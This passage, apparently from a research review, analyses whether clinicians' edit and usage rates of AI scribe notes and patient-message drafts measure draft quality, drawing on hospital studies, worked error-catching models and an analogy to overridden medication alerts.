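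Suppose each faulty draft has four errors, and the physician reviewing it catches each one with a probability of 0.70, independently of the others. She edits 99% of faulty drafts but signs 76% with at least one error remaining. If an upgrade halves the errors to two per faulty draft, she still edits 91% but signs only 51% with an error remaining. The number of corrections per draft would be a better measure in this case, because it would halve along with the errors. In practice, though, her chances of catching each error are probably not independent, because a physician who skims a draft is likely to miss all four. The more often that happens, the more accurate the simple model becomes.

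The model also assumes that editing never adds an error. For instance, a physician who pastes in last month's medication list may bring back a drug the patient has since stopped. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 66,297 note sections at UC Irvine before and after editing, looking for words that can portray patients negatively. Clinicians removed 4,014 such terms and added 7,253, and the share of sections with at least one rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. Many of the terms on the list, such as "states" and "control", are often harmless, and an unkind word isn't necessarily a consequential error. But clinicians also added "unreliable" and "poor historian", which could affect how the next doctor treats the patient.

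*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested an experimental system that interviews patients and drafts notes for a supervising physician. The physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit in about 40% of cases. An independent panel compared edited and unedited notes and found no significant improvement in the appropriateness of the diagnoses or treatment plans.

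The model can account for errors that clinicians introduce while editing. If 2% of edits introduce a consequential error, the clinic at the start signs about 71 faulty notes per 1,000 instead of 60. Some of the benefit of less restyling would then be real, because clinicians who change fewer words have fewer chances to introduce an error.

**Errors that are harder to see.** A single catch rate hides large differences between types of error. Omissions made up 88 of the 127 errors that Biro and colleagues counted. They argue that omissions may be the hardest to catch, because the clinician has to remember what the patient said rather than recognise a wrong statement on the page. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

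An upgrade can change the mix of errors. Suppose that half of the 200 errors per 1,000 drafts are wrong statements, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and half are omissions, which they catch 50% of the time. The average catch rate is still 70%, and 60 errors remain in the signed drafts. Removing either kind of error halves *p*. If an upgrade removes all the wrong statements, the share edited falls to 52.5%, and 50 errors remain in the signed drafts. If it removes all the omissions instead, the share edited falls only to 54.5%, but only 10 errors remain in the signed drafts. Reviewers are equally careful in both cases, but the upgrade that reduces editing more helps patients much less.

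**Restyling and checking can go together.** The model treats *s* and *d* as separate, but a physician who rewrites a sentence has at least read it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues to a problem and can miss them or raise false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives a formula for this. The probability of missing an error is

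miss probability = Φ(a − b√I)

where *b* is the size of the error and *I* is the precision of the evidence, which grows with the reviewer's ability and the number of inspection steps. The threshold *a* is higher when the reviewer tolerates fewer false alarms, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability.

Suppose a reviewer mistakenly changes 5% of sound text and catches 70% of errors of a certain size. Under the formula, she would catch only 29% of errors half that size. If she became more reluctant to change the draft and cut her false alarms to 1%, she would catch 44% of the original errors. Her unnecessary changes count towards *s*, so *s* and *d* would fall together. A clinic that finds its physicians restyling less therefore shouldn't assume that their checking is unaffected.

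### When the edit rate would be a sound proxy

Machine-learning researchers who train models on user edits often make a much simpler assumption about edits. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) assumes that users typically edit a response to fix its deficiencies, and penalises the model by the amount of editing it causes. For clinical drafts, this assumption would require *s* to be close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with the ungrounded edits that Jeong and colleagues found in many notes.

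A hospital can manage with weaker conditions. If *s* and *d* both stay constant, the share edited is a straight line in *p*:

share edited = s + (1 − s)d × p

With *s* at 0.50 and *d* at 0.70, the slope is 0.35, so every 10-point fall in *p* lowers the share edited by 3.5 points. The hospital can interpret the direction of the change without knowing either value. The catch rate doesn't have to be high, but a low one weakens the signal. At *d* = 0.35, the same improvement lowers the rate by only 1.75 points, which takes about four times as many drafts to detect. Since *p*(1 − *d*) falls along with *p*, fewer edits would also mean fewer signed errors.

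Keeping *s* constant partly means comparing similar notes and clinicians, because billing rules, note templates, the mix of visits and the choice of clinicians all affect *s*. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how much they changed the vocabulary of drafts. Most (175) were moderate editors, 28 made far larger changes, and four left every section unchanged. Suppose clinicians who edit 60% of their drafts produce 85% of a clinic's notes, and clinicians who edit 40% produce the rest. The share edited is 57%. If the second group's part of the notes grows from 15% to 32.5%, the share edited falls to 53.5% without any change in the drafts or in any clinician's editing habits.

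Keeping *d* constant is harder. It requires the same mix of easy and hard errors, the same review time, and clinicians who stay vigilant as the drafts improve. The improvement the hospital hopes to detect is also the change most likely to make clinicians less vigilant.

A lower edit rate is easiest to attribute to a change in the drafts when a hospital randomly assigns the old and new versions of an AI scribe to the same clinicians' visits during the same weeks, without telling them which is which. The clinicians' tastes and general level of trust then apply to both versions, so they are much less likely to explain a difference in the share of drafts edited. Even so, clinicians could edit the new version less because it replaces visible errors with omissions that are harder to notice. The comparison also wouldn't measure how many errors remain in the notes clinicians sign with either version.

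## Records of edited scribe notes in routine care

In the published records of scribe use, clinicians chose whether to use the scribe and edited as they normally would, with no random assignment of drafts. O'Kane and colleagues found that few studies of these systems measure the editing burden. The most detailed figures come from the University of California's health systems in Davis and Irvine and from an emergency department in Melbourne. At all three sites, some clinicians or notes had far more editing than others, but the sites differ on whether clinicians mostly cut the drafts or add to them.

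### Edits and quality ratings at UC Davis

In the UC Davis pilot in July and August 2024, 31 physicians, three-quarters of them in family practice or internal medicine, created 7,545 notes with the scribe. One physician created 10 notes and another created 809. Taylor and colleagues report that in the 960 notes with edit data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words per note. They changed less than 2.5% in a quarter of the notes and more than 21.9% in another quarter, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

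Individual physicians differed much more, changing from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words on average, or about 6 to 208 words in a 300-word note. A few rewritten notes can raise the average of a physician who rarely used the scribe, so this range may exaggerate differences in lasting habits, but chance is unlikely to explain all of a 36-fold difference.

The physicians also rated the severity of four types of error in 356 drafts, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Taylor and colleagues turned these ratings into a quality score that starts at 4 and loses 0.2 points per level of severity for each type of error. The table shows the scores and edits for each specialty.

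| Specialty | Notes with edit data | Median words changed | Drafts rated | Median quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 571 | 8.3% | 182 | 4.0 |
| Internal medicine | 364 | 9.5% | 115 | 4.0 |
| Otolaryngology | 21 | 34.4% | 26 | 4.0 |
| Pediatrics | 4 | 22.4% | 18 | 3.8 |

Otolaryngologists (ear, nose and throat specialists) changed four times as much of their drafts as family physicians did, yet the median scores are the same. The median compares specialties only roughly, because 68% of all rated drafts scored a full 4.0, and any specialty in which most drafts had no reported problem has a median of 4.0. The score is also lenient, since a draft whose only fault is an error of the highest severity, such as wrongly telling a patient to stay on the current dose of metformin, still scores 3.

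All 26 otolaryngology drafts scored 4.0, while some family practice drafts scored as low as 1.8. The form asked only about errors, so a physician who shortened or reformatted a draft would have had nothing to report, while one who added missing information could have reported an omission. If the two sets of figures described the same drafts, the otolaryngologists must have mostly cut and restyled them.

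Taylor and colleagues did not link edits to ratings note by note. If the 960 notes with edit data were a random selection from the pilot, only about 45 of the 356 rated drafts would be among them. The 21 edited otolaryngology notes and the 26 rated drafts may not overlap. They also came from at most three physicians, so the 34.4% could largely reflect one person's habits. The table shows that physicians in a specialty can edit heavily and report no errors, but it can't show whether heavily edited drafts were as good as lightly edited ones.

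The pilot figures allow a rough estimate of how much editing had nothing to do with errors. Physicians edited 85% of the notes with edit data, and reported an error of severity 1 or higher in 32% of the drafts they rated. If both groups of notes were typical of the pilot and physicians corrected every error they reported, they must also have edited about 78% of the drafts in which they found no error. Flawless drafts would therefore have reduced the share edited only from 85% to 78%.

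Eliminating serious errors is the improvement that matters most to patients, but it would hardly change the share of notes edited. Physicians found serious errors in 5.3% of the rated drafts. On the same assumptions, a scribe that stopped making them, with no other change, would lower the share edited by at most about 1.2 percentage points. With 1,000 notes in each quarter, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points, so a fall that small could easily be chance. Even with 10,000 notes in each quarter, a 1.2-point fall would only just exceed the margin.

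The overall median of 9.0% also comes from a narrow group. Family practice and internal medicine supplied 935 of the 960 notes with edit data, and dermatology, obstetrics and endocrinology supplied none. A hospital that used 9% as a benchmark for surgeons would be comparing them with primary care physicians who had volunteered to try the scribe.

### Clinicians and note sections at UC Irvine

UC Irvine has a much larger collection. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* compares 71,173 drafted note sections with their final versions, from 34,726 visits between December 2023 and April 2025. The 241 clinicians used a scribe made by Abridge. The researchers counted terms from a dictionary that pairs everyday phrases, such as "high blood pressure", with clinical ones, such as "hypertension", and compared the counts before and after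 editing. They did not calculate an edit distance.

As expected, clinicians replaced some everyday language with clinical language, but this was a small part of the editing. Everyday terms fell by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1%, so clinicians were mainly removing text of both kinds. Only about 1% of the deleted everyday terms were confirmed to have been replaced by a clinical equivalent. The change in the number of terms therefore roughly measures how much a clinician shortened the draft, but it is a poor measure of corrections, since correcting a dose leaves the count the same.

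The researchers used the counts to sort the 207 clinicians who had more than ten sections each. Their method, k-means clustering, puts people with similar figures together in a number of groups chosen beforehand, in this case three:

- **Moderate editors** (175 clinicians) removed an average of 16.5 everyday terms per section, after subtracting those they added. The count stayed the same in 5.5% of their sections.
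- **Heavy editors** (28 clinicians) removed 133.2, about eight times as many, and the count stayed the same in 1.7% of their sections.
- **Near-zero editors** (four clinicians) had no change in any section.

The method would have produced three groups even if editing habits varied smoothly across clinicians, so the groups are a convenient summary, not evidence of three distinct types of clinician. The measure doesn't adjust for length, so some heavy editors may simply have had long visits with long drafts. The near-zero editors may have corrected doses or dates without affecting the count, or they may have signed every draft unchanged. The researchers describe them as having accepted their drafts, which is the most likely reading, but the figures would be the same whether or not they checked the drafts carefully first.

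A few clinicians who edit almost nothing have a large effect on a clinic's average. If every clinician counts equally, the average share of unchanged sections is about 6.8%, but it falls to 5.0% without the four who make almost no edits. Those four are 2% of the clinicians and account for more than a quarter of the apparent acceptance. If two of them left, the rate would drop noticeably even though nobody's editing had changed.

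The collection also shows how editing differs between parts of a note:

| Section | Sections compared | Everyday terms deleted per section | Share of the draft's everyday terms deleted | Clinical terms added per section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of present illness | 34,569 | 18.8 | 43.5% | 5.0 |
| Assessment and plan | 24,310 | 13.2 | 34.7% | 9.2 |
| Results | 6,832 | 5.3 | 73.1% | 1.6 |
| Physical examination | 5,462 | 3.4 | 59.4% | 2.2 |

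Clinicians made the most deletions in the history and the fewest in the examination, but they deleted the largest share of terms from the results and the smallest from the assessment and plan. These rankings differ because the sections differ in length. The average history draft contained about 43 everyday terms and the average results draft about seven, so deleting five terms left most of a history intact but removed most of a results section.

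The researchers emphasise the number of deletions and conclude that clinicians change the narrative sections more than the structured ones. That number is the right measure of how much work editing takes. A hospital deciding which sections its scribe drafts well should instead look at the share of each section's text that was deleted, which was highest in the results section. The plan had the lowest share deleted but the most added clinical terms, so deletions alone would make it look more finished than it was.

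In a different study of UC Irvine notes, on words that express uncertainty, Zhou and colleagues counted 216,199 dropped sentences, 165,939 new ones and 52,542 reworded ones in 62,811 sections. Clinicians dropped about four sentences for every three they added. They deleted or added whole sentences far more often than they reworded them, partly because the study counted each heavily rewritten sentence as one dropped and one new. The new sentences averaged about 40 words per section, with a standard deviation of 86, so a small number of sections received very long insertions. These would pull up any average based on words added.

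### Longer notes in a Melbourne emergency department

In the Melbourne records, by contrast, clinicians mostly added text. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covers four weeks in June and July 2025 at St Vincent's Hospital, where doctors used the scribe for 248 visits. The paper's listed affiliations include NexusMD.ai, the company that makes the scribe. The word totals given earlier work out to eight words added for each one deleted. Doctors added a median of 50 words to a note and deleted a median of zero, so at least half the notes lost no text. The typical note grew from 168 words to 203.

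The difference from UC Irvine may arise because emergency doctors want different things in a note from doctors in outpatient clinics, because the Melbourne scribe writes more briefly, or because the Melbourne doctors were less willing to delete. These explanations can't be separated using the records, since the specialty, product, country and clinicians all differ. A measure based on deletions, such as the share of drafted words that survives, would rank the Melbourne scribe far above the Irvine one, even though the Melbourne doctors typically wrote the equivalent of almost a third of a draft themselves.

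*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* also checked whether the information doctors added was already in the transcript of the recording. The researchers used a language model for this because doctors rarely use the exact words of the conversation. They divided the doctors' changes into 872 additions and 271 deletions. Of the additions, 722 (83%) contained information that was in the transcript but that the scribe had left out.

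The proportion was 95% for the impression section, where the doctor gives the likely diagnosis, and 77% for the management plan. The figure for the impression is surprisingly high, since doctors often don't tell the patient the diagnosis they have in mind. The scribe at St Vincent's accepted dictation as well as recorded conversation, so some doctors probably dictated their conclusions before the scribe wrote the draft.

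Dictation may also help explain why these results differ so much from those of Jeong and colleagues, who estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. Their data cover only the assessment and plan. The closest Melbourne equivalents, the impression and the management plan, had 52 additions that were not in the transcript, which could affect at most 21% of the 248 notes. The comparison is imperfect because Jeong and colleagues also count changes other than additions, but the gap suggests that the share of ungrounded edits depends heavily on how much a doctor says aloud, which is not a property of the scribe.

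Low uptake also limits the Melbourne results. The hospital offered the scribe to 63 doctors, of whom 20 used it, and trainees wrote three-quarters of the notes. The doctors who found the drafts least useful may have stopped early or never started, so the records may contain few or none of their edits. Similarly, according to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 163 clinicians at UC Irvine had used the scribe by the start of 2026, but only 87 had more than 50 visits with it. Records of edits therefore overrepresent the people who kept using the tool.

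### How much depends on the clinician, specialty, section and vendor

None of these studies estimates how much clinician, specialty, note section and vendor each contribute to the variation in editing. That would take a statistical model that estimates all four effects together, with many notes from each clinician. The published figures support only a rough ranking of the four.

The amount of editing seems to depend most on the clinician. At UC Irvine, the median clinician removed a net 8.0 everyday terms from the history and 2.0 from the physical examination. The differences between clinicians within the history were much larger, with an interquartile range of 35.6 terms, compared with 13.5 for the assessment and plan. The pattern was similar at UC Davis, where physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, while the two largest specialties had medians of 8.3% and 9.5%.

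The section of the note comes next, although its effect depends on the measure, as the reversed rankings show. It also affects other comparisons, such as those between clinicians. A clinician who uses the scribe only for histories will appear to edit more terms per section than a colleague who uses it for examinations, even if both would edit the same draft in the same way.

Evidence on specialty is weaker and partly contradictory. At UC Irvine, the median clinician removed 7 everyday terms per section in medical specialties, 10 in primary care and 13 in surgical specialties. The heavy editing at UC Davis fits this order, since otolaryngology is a surgical specialty. But the UC Irvine averages put primary care first at 28.9 terms, followed by surgery at 23.4 and medicine at 17.1. The differences between specialties were not statistically significant (p = 0.083), and the researchers attribute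 the variation to the mix of sections each specialty drafts.

A p-value of 0.083 means that differences at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time if the specialties did not differ. This neither establishes a difference nor rules one out. An earlier UC Irvine analysis, which *Clinicians' rationale* summarises, found that editing varies by specialty, section and individual style. Editing probably differs between specialties, but by less than it does between clinicians in the same specialty.

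Zhou and colleagues made the only comparison of vendors in the same health system, and it covers a single kind of edit. For two scribes, which they call Vendor A and Vendor B, they counted how often clinicians changed expressions of uncertainty when rewording a sentence. Clinicians made no such change in 89.1% of Vendor A's sections and 91.1% of Vendor B's. They made none in 90.0% of sections in primary care and 89.1% in other specialties.

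These differences are one or two percentage points. With more than 60,000 sections, even smaller differences can be statistically significant, particularly since the tests treat sections by the same clinician as independent. The researchers also did not adjust for which clinicians used which scribe. If a few heavy editors used Vendor A, its drafts would look worse than they were. For most kinds of editing, including corrections of clinical facts, these records provide no fair comparison of vendors.

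A hospital can avoid much of this trouble by comparing each clinician's notes with their own earlier ones, section by section, which cancels out differences in taste between colleagues. Changes in a clinician's habits over time would remain, and these are harder to separate from changes in the scribe.

### Errors that leave no edit behind

The 143 unedited notes at UC Davis could have been the best drafts in the pilot or the ones physicians read least, and the vendor's data would show 0% changed in either case. If physicians left drafts alone only after checking them and finding them sound, none of the 143 notes would contain a serious error. If physicians signed them without reading them, and those drafts were as error-prone as the rated ones, about eight of the notes (5.3%) would contain one.

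The Melbourne study had to make an assumption about reading time for the same reason. Its estimate that the scribe saved 7.1 hours over the 248 notes allows 3.1 hours for doctors to read the drafts, or about 45 seconds per note, based on a typical adult's reading speed of 238 words per minute. Doctors who skimmed would have saved more, and doctors who checked the draft against their memory of the visit would have saved less. The records contain the transcript, the draft and the final note, but no information about how closely doctors read the drafts.

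Even a better measure of edits would miss a wrong dose that a physician signs unchanged, because the distance between the draft and the signed note would be zero. Jeong and colleagues mention a 2026 preprint by Garcia-Agundez and colleagues, *A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation*, which tries distances based on wording, meaning and clinical content. Jinoos Yazdany, who gave the tacrolimus example, is a co-author of the preprint. Jeong and colleagues call such distances coarse proxies because they track whether a note had a clinically meaningful edit without describing what changed. A clinical distance is still an improvement, since it should give a corrected dose more weight than a reordered paragraph.

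*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* accepts the similarity between draft and final note as an indicator of workload, but rejects it as a measure of correctness, safety or quality. It recommends combining similarity with automatic detection of changed doses and negations, and with clinical audits of a sample of notes. Only the audits can find errors that nobody corrected.

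O'Kane and colleagues cite research on older dictation software in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A log of edits would have recorded most of those corrections, but the remaining errors were found only because someone independently checked the reviewed notes.

UC Davis has begun to compare the vendor's edit figures with physicians' ratings, which could show whether the two are correlated. The result will be easier to interpret if different physicians edit and rate the notes, since a physician who skims a draft will probably make few edits and also report few errors.

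## Records of used message drafts and overridden alerts

A physician has to write a note for every visit, so she must fix or replace a poor scribe draft. She can more easily ignore a poor message draft and type her own reply, phone the patient, or decide that the message needs no answer. Hospital records of message drafts therefore mostly show whether clinicians started from the draft, and contain much less information about what they changed.

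### How often clinicians start from the draft

Most published rates come from pilots of the reply tool in Epic's record system. Stanford ran one of the earliest in the summer of 2023, and its rate was 11%, 14% or 20%, depending on the calculation. English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, tested the tool in nine clinics at UCHealth, a health system in Colorado. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed audit logs from NYU Langone, a health system in New York City. Another pilot covered 13 specialties. The table lists these pilots alongside the Dutch hospital.

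| Site | Period | Users | Rate is a share of | Drafts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Jul–Aug 2023 | 162 | replies with a draft available, averaged by clinician | 20% |
| UCHealth | Sep 2023–Mar 2024 | 166 | all drafts generated | 12% |
| 13-specialty pilot | Aug 2023–Jul 2024 | 323 | generated drafts (mean) | 38% |
| NYU Langone | Oct 2023–Aug 2024 | 75 | cases in which the system showed a draft | 19.4% |
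| Dutch hospital | Mar–Jun 2024 | 100 | replies sent | 58% |

The Dutch rate is nearly five times UCHealth's, but the two hospitals counted different things. UCHealth divided 2,596 used drafts by all 21,323 that the system generated, including any for messages that nobody answered. Including those drafts can lower the rate a lot. At NYU, the system drafted a reply to every incoming message, and 80% of those messages got no reply. NYU's rate of 19.4% is almost certainly a share of replies, because if it were a share of all drafts, staff would have started 97% of their replies from one. Counted UCHealth's way, NYU's rate would be about 4%. If two-fifths of UCHealth's drafts were for messages that nobody answered, clinicians there used about 20% of the rest.

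The Dutch study also collected few replies for its length. Its 100 clinicians sent 919 replies in 16 weeks, or about nine each. All of them had completed a compulsory online course before they got access, so they were probably more interested in the tool than the average clinician.

Results also vary by role, but not in a consistent direction. At UCHealth, 11 of 12 nurses agreed that the tool let them reply more quickly, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians. English and colleagues suggest that physicians may receive more complex messages, which are harder for a language model to answer. In the 13-specialty pilot, clinicians used 43% of drafts and scheduling staff used 33%. At Stanford, clinical pharmacists in primary care used 44% and nurses in the same clinics used 11%, but there were only eight pharmacists and four nurses.

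The pilots are also old. All of them had ended by August 2024, and at least four used GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. The live pilots in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* usually had low adoption, and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used. These findings may not hold for current tools.

### A rise that followed better instructions

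During the NYU study, the hospital revised its prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with each message. Utilisation rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, most likely because the new drafts suited staff better. Mandal and colleagues found that staff tended to choose concise drafts with more information. Physicians favoured shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

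This is one of the few cases in which researchers can link a change in a rate to a known change in the drafts. It is still weak evidence that the new prompts caused the change, because no group of staff kept the old prompts for comparison, and people also got used to the tool over the ten months. The initial 12% rate may also be based on few replies. If the rate never went above 20%, an overall average of 19.4% means that at most about one reply in 13 came when the rate was 12%. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, a release from the university's engineering school, gives a total of more than 55,000 messages. If a fifth of them were answered, one reply in 13 would be roughly 800 or 900 replies, though rounding in the published rates makes this estimate approximate.

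Even if the prompts caused the whole rise, the drafts may have become more convenient without becoming more accurate. In the model set out earlier, that kind of change raised both utilisation and the number of faulty messages sent.

*Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* describes the opposite experience at another institution. Its team improved the prompt, which raised the quality of the drafts in testing and reduced negative comments in use, but utilisation did not rise once the researchers accounted for provider type. Utilisation went from 18% to 36% only after 17 nurse clinicians joined, bringing the group to 44, and the team provided more training.

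The new members could account for the whole increase. If the nurses received half of the drafts and used 54% of them, while everyone else stayed at 18%, the overall rate would be 36%. A manager who saw only the percentages would conclude that this institution had improved its drafts more than NYU had.

### Why a draft goes unused

Lee (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, calls draft use a poor indicator of any real effect on clinicians' workload or patient care. This is partly because clinicians leave drafts unused for different reasons. A draft may be wrong or unneeded, it may take longer to fix than a reply takes to type, or the clinician may never have looked at it. Only the first two reasons come close to a judgement on the text, and a clinician who finds a draft unneeded is really judging the patient's message.

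**Wrong drafts.** Lee and a second physician examined 201 drafts written for primary care messages at a large academic centre in Ohio, of which 139 answered general messages and the rest clerical ones. They found a problem with the information in 56 of the general drafts. Of these, 34 did not address what the patient wanted to know, 21 were inaccurate about how the clinic works, and 11 were "simply wrong"; some had more than one problem. The reviewers could not see the patients' charts, so they may have missed some errors.

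A draft can also be medically reasonable but wrong for the person receiving it. At UCHealth, a draft reply to a patient with unusual nasal discharge raised the possibility of a leak of the fluid around the brain. English and colleagues note that the reply might have suited a neurosurgery clinic but wasn't relevant in the clinic that received it. The tool had no information about the clinic's specialty.

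In Lee's sample, 46% of drafts had both strengths and limitations in communication, 26% had only strengths, and 27% had only limitations. A clinician with a mixed draft has to decide whether the good part is worth keeping, and two clinicians who agree about its faults can differ on whether to use it.

The clearest examples of unneeded drafts are those for messages at NYU that got no reply. The sender may have thanked the clinic or reported that a symptom had gone. Better text would not have led a clinician to use these drafts, but Mandal and colleagues point out that staff may still have had to review them.

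The best test of how drafts affect the time physicians spend on replies is a randomised study at UC San Diego. Tai-Seale and colleagues assigned 52 volunteer physicians in family and internal medicine to receive drafts either immediately (25) or after three weeks (27). A second comparison group consisted of 70 physicians in the same departments who had not volunteered. The researchers compared periods with and without access to drafts, whether or not the physicians used them, over nearly 10,700 replies.

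| | Estimated change with access to drafts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Read time | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Reply time | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of reply | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

Physicians read for longer and sent longer replies, and any saving in reply time was small enough to be due to chance. The median read time rose modestly in the immediate group, from 26 to 31 seconds. It also rose from 25 to 29 seconds in the waiting group before those physicians had any drafts, so something other than the drafts caused part of the increase. The estimates in the table adjust for trends that all the groups shared.

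The Dutch records suggest that physicians save reading time by choosing a blank reply. Those who did so made the choice after a median of 34 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for those who kept at least a tenth of the draft. The blank-reply group then took longer to write (88 seconds against 74), and total times were almost the same (157 and 153 seconds). Clinicians who pressed the draft button and then deleted nearly all the text spent 100 seconds writing. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues did not assign the messages at random, so the blank replies may have gone to different kinds of questions.

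Time savings don't fully explain whether people use drafts. In the 13-specialty pilot, drafts saved support staff about 23 seconds a message and clinicians only three, yet clinicians used drafts more often than scheduling staff did. At NYU, staff who used a draft took a median of 331 seconds to respond, against 355 without one, but staff still left four in five drafts unused. Some clinicians value a sympathetic opening sentence or find editing easier than starting from scratch, while others find editing harder. In Lee's pilot, two of the six physicians withdrew early, and the other four voted unanimously against adopting the tool because reviewing and editing drafts added to their mental effort.

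Clinicians sometimes reply without using a draft because they never saw one. At UC San Diego, the system showed the message without a draft if the draft wasn't ready within four minutes. At Stanford, 25% of the messages that clinicians answered had no draft. The system excluded most of these because the message was not in English, had an attachment or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf, and technical limits accounted for the rest. Hospitals can remove such cases from the denominator if the system records them. It is harder to identify physicians who had a draft on screen but didn't look at it. NYU's clinicians could also reply through their usual interface, and a clinician who does that out of habit has not rejected the draft.

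### Estimating edits without a log

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, had no log of clinicians using or editing drafts, because their hospital network, Dartmouth Health, does not use language models for live patient messages. They instead compared model drafts with replies that clinicians had written on their own, and estimated the editing needed to turn a draft into the clinician's reply.

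Their software splits the clinician's reply into sentences. A small language model, which the researchers trained on examples that experts had labelled, then looks for matching content in the draft. Matches can stay. Any part of the clinician's reply without a match is an expected addition, and any leftover text in the draft is an expected deletion. The matching model agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time. Two fractions follow, which the researchers combine into one score:

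precision = matched content ÷ all content in the draft

recall = matched content ÷ all content in the clinician's reply

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A draft that needs no changes scores 1, and one with nothing in common with the clinician's reply scores 0. The best drafts, which scored 0.26, came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that described the typical elements of a clinician's reply. A much smaller model that Seegmiller and colleagues trained for the task scored 0.25. The researchers conclude that either model would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%.

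That saving has an unusual baseline. The score counts deletions and additions equally, and it compares them with the work of deleting the entire draft and then writing the whole reply. The published precision and recall give approximate amounts for each 100 units of content in the clinician's own reply:

| Starting text | Units in the draft | Kept | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro draft | 215 | 43 | 172 | 57 |
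| Another clinician's reply | 96 | 25 | 71 | 75 |

Editing the Gemini draft takes 229 units of work, about 27% less than the 315 needed to delete the whole draft and write everything. This is not the saving over having no draft, because a physician who ignores the draft deletes nothing and writes 100 units. On typing alone she would save more by editing, about 43%, since she can delete a paragraph with a few keystrokes. She would still have to read the 172 units she removes before deciding to remove them.

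The second row shows more about what an edit rate can measure. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored 0.24, about the same as the best model. Both replies came from competent people answering the same message, so most of the expected editing had nothing to do with errors. Clinicians differed even on what kind of content to include. For instance, they rarely agreed on whether to tell the patient what to do if things got worse.

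The 25–26% estimate comes from 100 partly artificial messages. On 300 real patient messages, which the researchers did not send to commercial models, three small models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14. For both sets, paid clinicians wrote the comparison replies for the study, guided by a list of recommended elements. Clinicians replying on a busy working day would probably write less, and so delete more of a long draft.

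The drafts and clinicians' replies also differed in content. Without special adaptation, the small models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% of clinicians' replies. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies, and the models did so in 2% of drafts. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested that the drug might call for a change in diet, and the physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. That edit changed only a short passage, but it could matter more than extensive trimming.

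Dartmouth also says that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies, but the study did not time anyone, so this is a conjecture. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if clinicians edited less than 30% of it. Clinicians would delete about 80% of the text in the Gemini drafts, which is far above his 30% threshold.

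Newer systems may produce drafts that need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, where lower is better, Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, while drafts the hospital produced with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.46 and 1.41. The researchers selected the messages and did not measure editing time, so the ratings show only that clinicians expected less work.

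### Overridden alerts

Hospitals faced a similar measurement problem with medication alerts long before they had AI drafts. Sanghavi, Ngai and Bernard discuss these alerts in *Promoting Wellbeing by Creating Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, a conference abstract about a children's health system in Texas. They cite earlier work showing that American prescribers override more than 80% of medication warnings without interacting with them, and they take this as a sign that the warnings distract physicians more than they protect patients.

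Prescribers may well be right to override alerts, but the override rate alone can't establish it. A prescriber is right to dismiss a penicillin warning if the recorded "allergy" was an upset stomach twenty years ago, but wrong to dismiss a warning that the dose is too high for a patient with failing kidneys. The rate counts both as overrides. To tell them apart, pharmacists or physicians have to read the chart behind each override and judge whether it was appropriate for that patient.

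Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital reviews 1,000 alerts of each of these two kinds and finds the following:

| Alert | Overridden | Appropriately | Inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Dose too high for the kidneys | 800 | 320 | 480 |

Prescribers override both the allergy alert and the kidney alert 80% of the time, but the two need different remedies. The allergy alert is usually irrelevant, so the hospital should narrow it. The kidney alert is usually right, so the hospital should find out why prescribers dismiss it and make it more prominent. If the hospital switched off both alerts because of their override rate, it would lose a useful warning about kidney risks.

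Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If the hospital removes 500 allergy alerts that prescribers always dismissed correctly, prescribers override 300 of the remaining 500, and the rate falls from 80% to 60%. They still dismiss 40 alerts that they should have followed. Prescribers might pay more attention once there are fewer alerts, but the rate would fall even if they didn't.

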